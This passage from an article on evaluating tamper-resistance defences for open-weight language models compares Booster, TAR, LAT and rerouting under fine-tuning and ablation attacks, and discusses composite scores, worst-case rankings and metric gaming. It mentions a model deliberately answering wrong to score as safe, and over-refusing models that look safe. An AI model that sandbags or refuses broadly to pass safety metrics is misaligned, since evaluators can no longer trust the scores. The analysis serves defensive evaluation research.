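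3. Attack the finished model with both the weak and the full-strength versions, searching each one's settings again.

The tuned defences were Booster and a simplified TAR that simulates one step of fine-tuning instead of 64. Under the weak attack, tuning Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama-3-8B, the score started at the same level but fell only to 0.41. Tuning the simplified TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the strong attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, had a harm score of at least 0.82.

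A developer who tested only the weak attack could have reported that Booster removed almost 90% of the harm on Qwen3-8B. In the earlier notation, M fell by 0.49 while R stayed high.

The third stage searched the weak attack's settings again on the defended model, so the 0.07 isn't just the result of fitting one attack setting. Booster had learned to resist short runs with little harmful data. Tuning also reduced the damage to ordinary ability in five of six cases. The gain is therefore real, though only testing with the strong attack reveals how narrow it is.

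### Broken models that look safe

Like gibberish, excessive refusal and low ability can make an unhelpful model look safe. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that refuses every prompt containing risky words can look robust to jailbreaks. In TamperBench, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, while the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, so the smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

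Brugere and colleagues try to account for this with a composite score:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the request, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts refused. Taking the minimum prevents a low refusal rate from offsetting incoherent replies.

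Latent adversarial training on Llama-3.2-1B shows why such a correction is needed. Its average harm was 0.003, about as low as a score can go. But the model refused 86.8% of harmless prompts, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.467 to 0.309. The composite is therefore

0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 ≈ 0.09

while the undefended model, with average harm of 0.60, scores 0.38. Rerouting did something similar on Mistral-7B, where harm was 0.011 but only 62% of replies were coherent.

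The composite also reflects a judgement about how much weight to give usefulness. Averaged over the base models, the undefended models score higher than two of the seven defences, but a developer worried about catastrophic misuse might reasonably prefer a less useful model to an unsafe one. INSEP's designers chose the formula, and INSEP ranks first by it. Publishing separate scores for harm, over-refusal, coherence and ability lets readers apply their own weights and spot a broken model just as easily.

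### Average and worst-case rankings

The same benchmark reports the composite in two forms, one based on mean harm across the five attacks and the other on harm under the most effective attack against each model.

| Model | Composite, average harm | Rank | Composite, worst harm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 1 | 0.741 | 1 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.563 | 2 | 0.323 | 4 |
| ART | 0.556 | 3 | 0.403 | 2 |
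| LAT | 0.517 | 4 | 0.215 | 7 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 5 | 0.225 | 6 |
| Undefended | 0.469 | 6 | 0.170 | 8 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 7 | 0.230 | 5 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 8 | 0.326 | 3 |

LAT drops furthest. Its mean harm across the base models was 0.003 under prefilling and 0.043 under ACE, but 0.506 under Heretic. AMRA rises from last place to third because its weaknesses are more evenly spread.

For an open-weight model, the worst-case column is closer to the real risk but still understates it. Brugere and colleagues averaged each attack over several runs before taking the maximum, whereas an attacker could keep the most harmful run. The maximum also can only stay the same or rise as testers add attacks, so a defence tested against two attacks will tend to look better than an equally good one tested against ten. Worst-case scores are comparable only when every defence has faced the same attacks with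 the same amount of tuning.

### Several training runs

Chance can also reverse a ranking. In the comparison of BECON and RepNoise described earlier, RepNoise did much better at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but that result came from one random seed. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with three seeds, RepNoise's rates of harmful replies were 9.6%, 46.2% and 42.2%, and BECON's were 34.3%, 33.1% and 32.9%. The averages are almost equal, and RepNoise did better only on the first seed. In a longer attack of 20 passes through the data, RepNoise was again ahead on the first seed and behind on the other two.

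When results vary between attacks on the same model, the worst result for the defence is the one to use, as in the repeated tests of RepNoise. Variation between training runs of the defence is different, because a developer releases only one trained model and can test several before choosing. This variation shows how far to trust the method on a new model, but the released model still needs its own tests. Choosing the training run with the best score also brings back the regressional Goodhart effect, so the developer should test the chosen model again with attacks that weren't used to choose it.

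### Summary scores and whether they become targets

Most tests measure a model before and after an attack and ignore what happens in between. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a tamper resistance integral (TRI) that covers the whole run. At each checkpoint t of a fine-tuning attack, they multiply safety by capability, then add up the products over the run:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

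Safety is one minus accuracy on the hazardous-biology questions, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. The published values range from 0 to 1, so they amount to an average over the run.

Suppose two models start with a product of 0.45 and end at 0.18 after 500 steps, with measurements every 100 steps. The first stays at 0.45 until step 400, while the second falls to 0.18 by step 100 and stays there. Comparing only the endpoints would show no difference between the models, but their TRIs are about 0.42 and 0.21.

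Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked eleven models with four fine-tuning datasets at a single learning rate. Two models with no tamper defence scored best, Phi-3-mini at 0.358 and Qwen3-1.7B at 0.334. A LAT version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.321, a rerouted version scored 0.297, and a TAR version came last at 0.145. The undefended comparison, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.316. Halving the batch size alone moved its score by 0.022, so small differences between it and the other models mean little.

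TAR's result shows a flaw in how the integral measures safety. TAR's safety score averaged 0.917, which implies that it answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, as it sometimes did in TamperBench, and the formula counted those failures as extra safety. The capability factor lowered the total, so the final score still indicated that the model was broken.

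If developers trained on the integral, they could raise it in ways that add no protection. A model that knows the right answers and deliberately picks wrong ones would get a safety of 1, higher than the 0.75 of a model that knows nothing. A defence could also postpone its collapse until just after step 500, or work only at the learning rate used in the test. But a defence like SEAM, which is meant to ruin the model when it is attacked, would lose points when it works as intended.

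Other summary measures have the same weakness, and some are already targets. The search that produced the lopsided rerouting model optimised a low-compute stand-in for the composite score, using only two of the five attacks. TamperBench's software can also automatically tune a defence to lower harm after a chosen attack. This helps developers find better settings, but makes the chosen attack a training attack.

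Abandoning common tests would not solve the problem. Casper and colleagues warn that without them, developers have an incentive to pass their own evaluations with superficial safeguards. A standard suite lets evaluators compare defences, provided they also hold back some attacks until the defence is final and replace them once developers have seen them. Ideally, a separate team would choose the held-back attacks, since designers tend to think of attacks they have already prepared for.

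### Attackers without limits

Every model fails TamperBench's worst-case test, so it is hard to tell whether any defence makes attackers work harder. Brugere and colleagues had the same difficulty with fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, all seven defences scored within 0.07 of the undefended model. But under the worst ablation attack, their harm scores ranged from 0.049 to 0.701, even excluding the LAT model that refuses nearly everything. They left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark because it didn't distinguish the defences.

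Testing only against the strongest attackers is open to a fair objection. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make the attack burdensome. If every defence fails the test, the results cannot distinguish one that adds a minute of work from one that adds a month. Researchers might then drop methods that would have stopped many less capable attackers.

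Reporting harm at several attack budgets would avoid this, but the budgets need to reflect the time and money an attack actually takes. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Raising resistance from 50 steps to 500 might therefore make little difference to an attacker. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much the need for harmful training data would hinder attackers.

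A defense that makes attacks only modestly harder is still worth reporting if the claim names the attackers it covers. For example, tuned Booster held harm to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B against adapter training of up to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. Calling the model tamper-resistant would be wrong, because anyone with the weights can train it for more steps and with a larger share of harmful data. Tamirisa and colleagues describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other protections.

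*The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* proposes adding a field called "hardened_against" to the model card, the document that developers publish with a model. The field would list the families of attack that the model had passed. Users could then see, for example, that a model had been tested against PAIR but not AutoDAN, instead of reading a general statement that it is robust.

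A claim without such limits needs far more evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says worst-case analysis should cover fine-tuning, steering, direct edits to the model, pruning, quantization (storing the weights less precisely), distillation, merging with other models, and planted backdoors. TamperBench covers only part of that list, and Casper and colleagues found no framework that covers all of it. They also knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developers had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.
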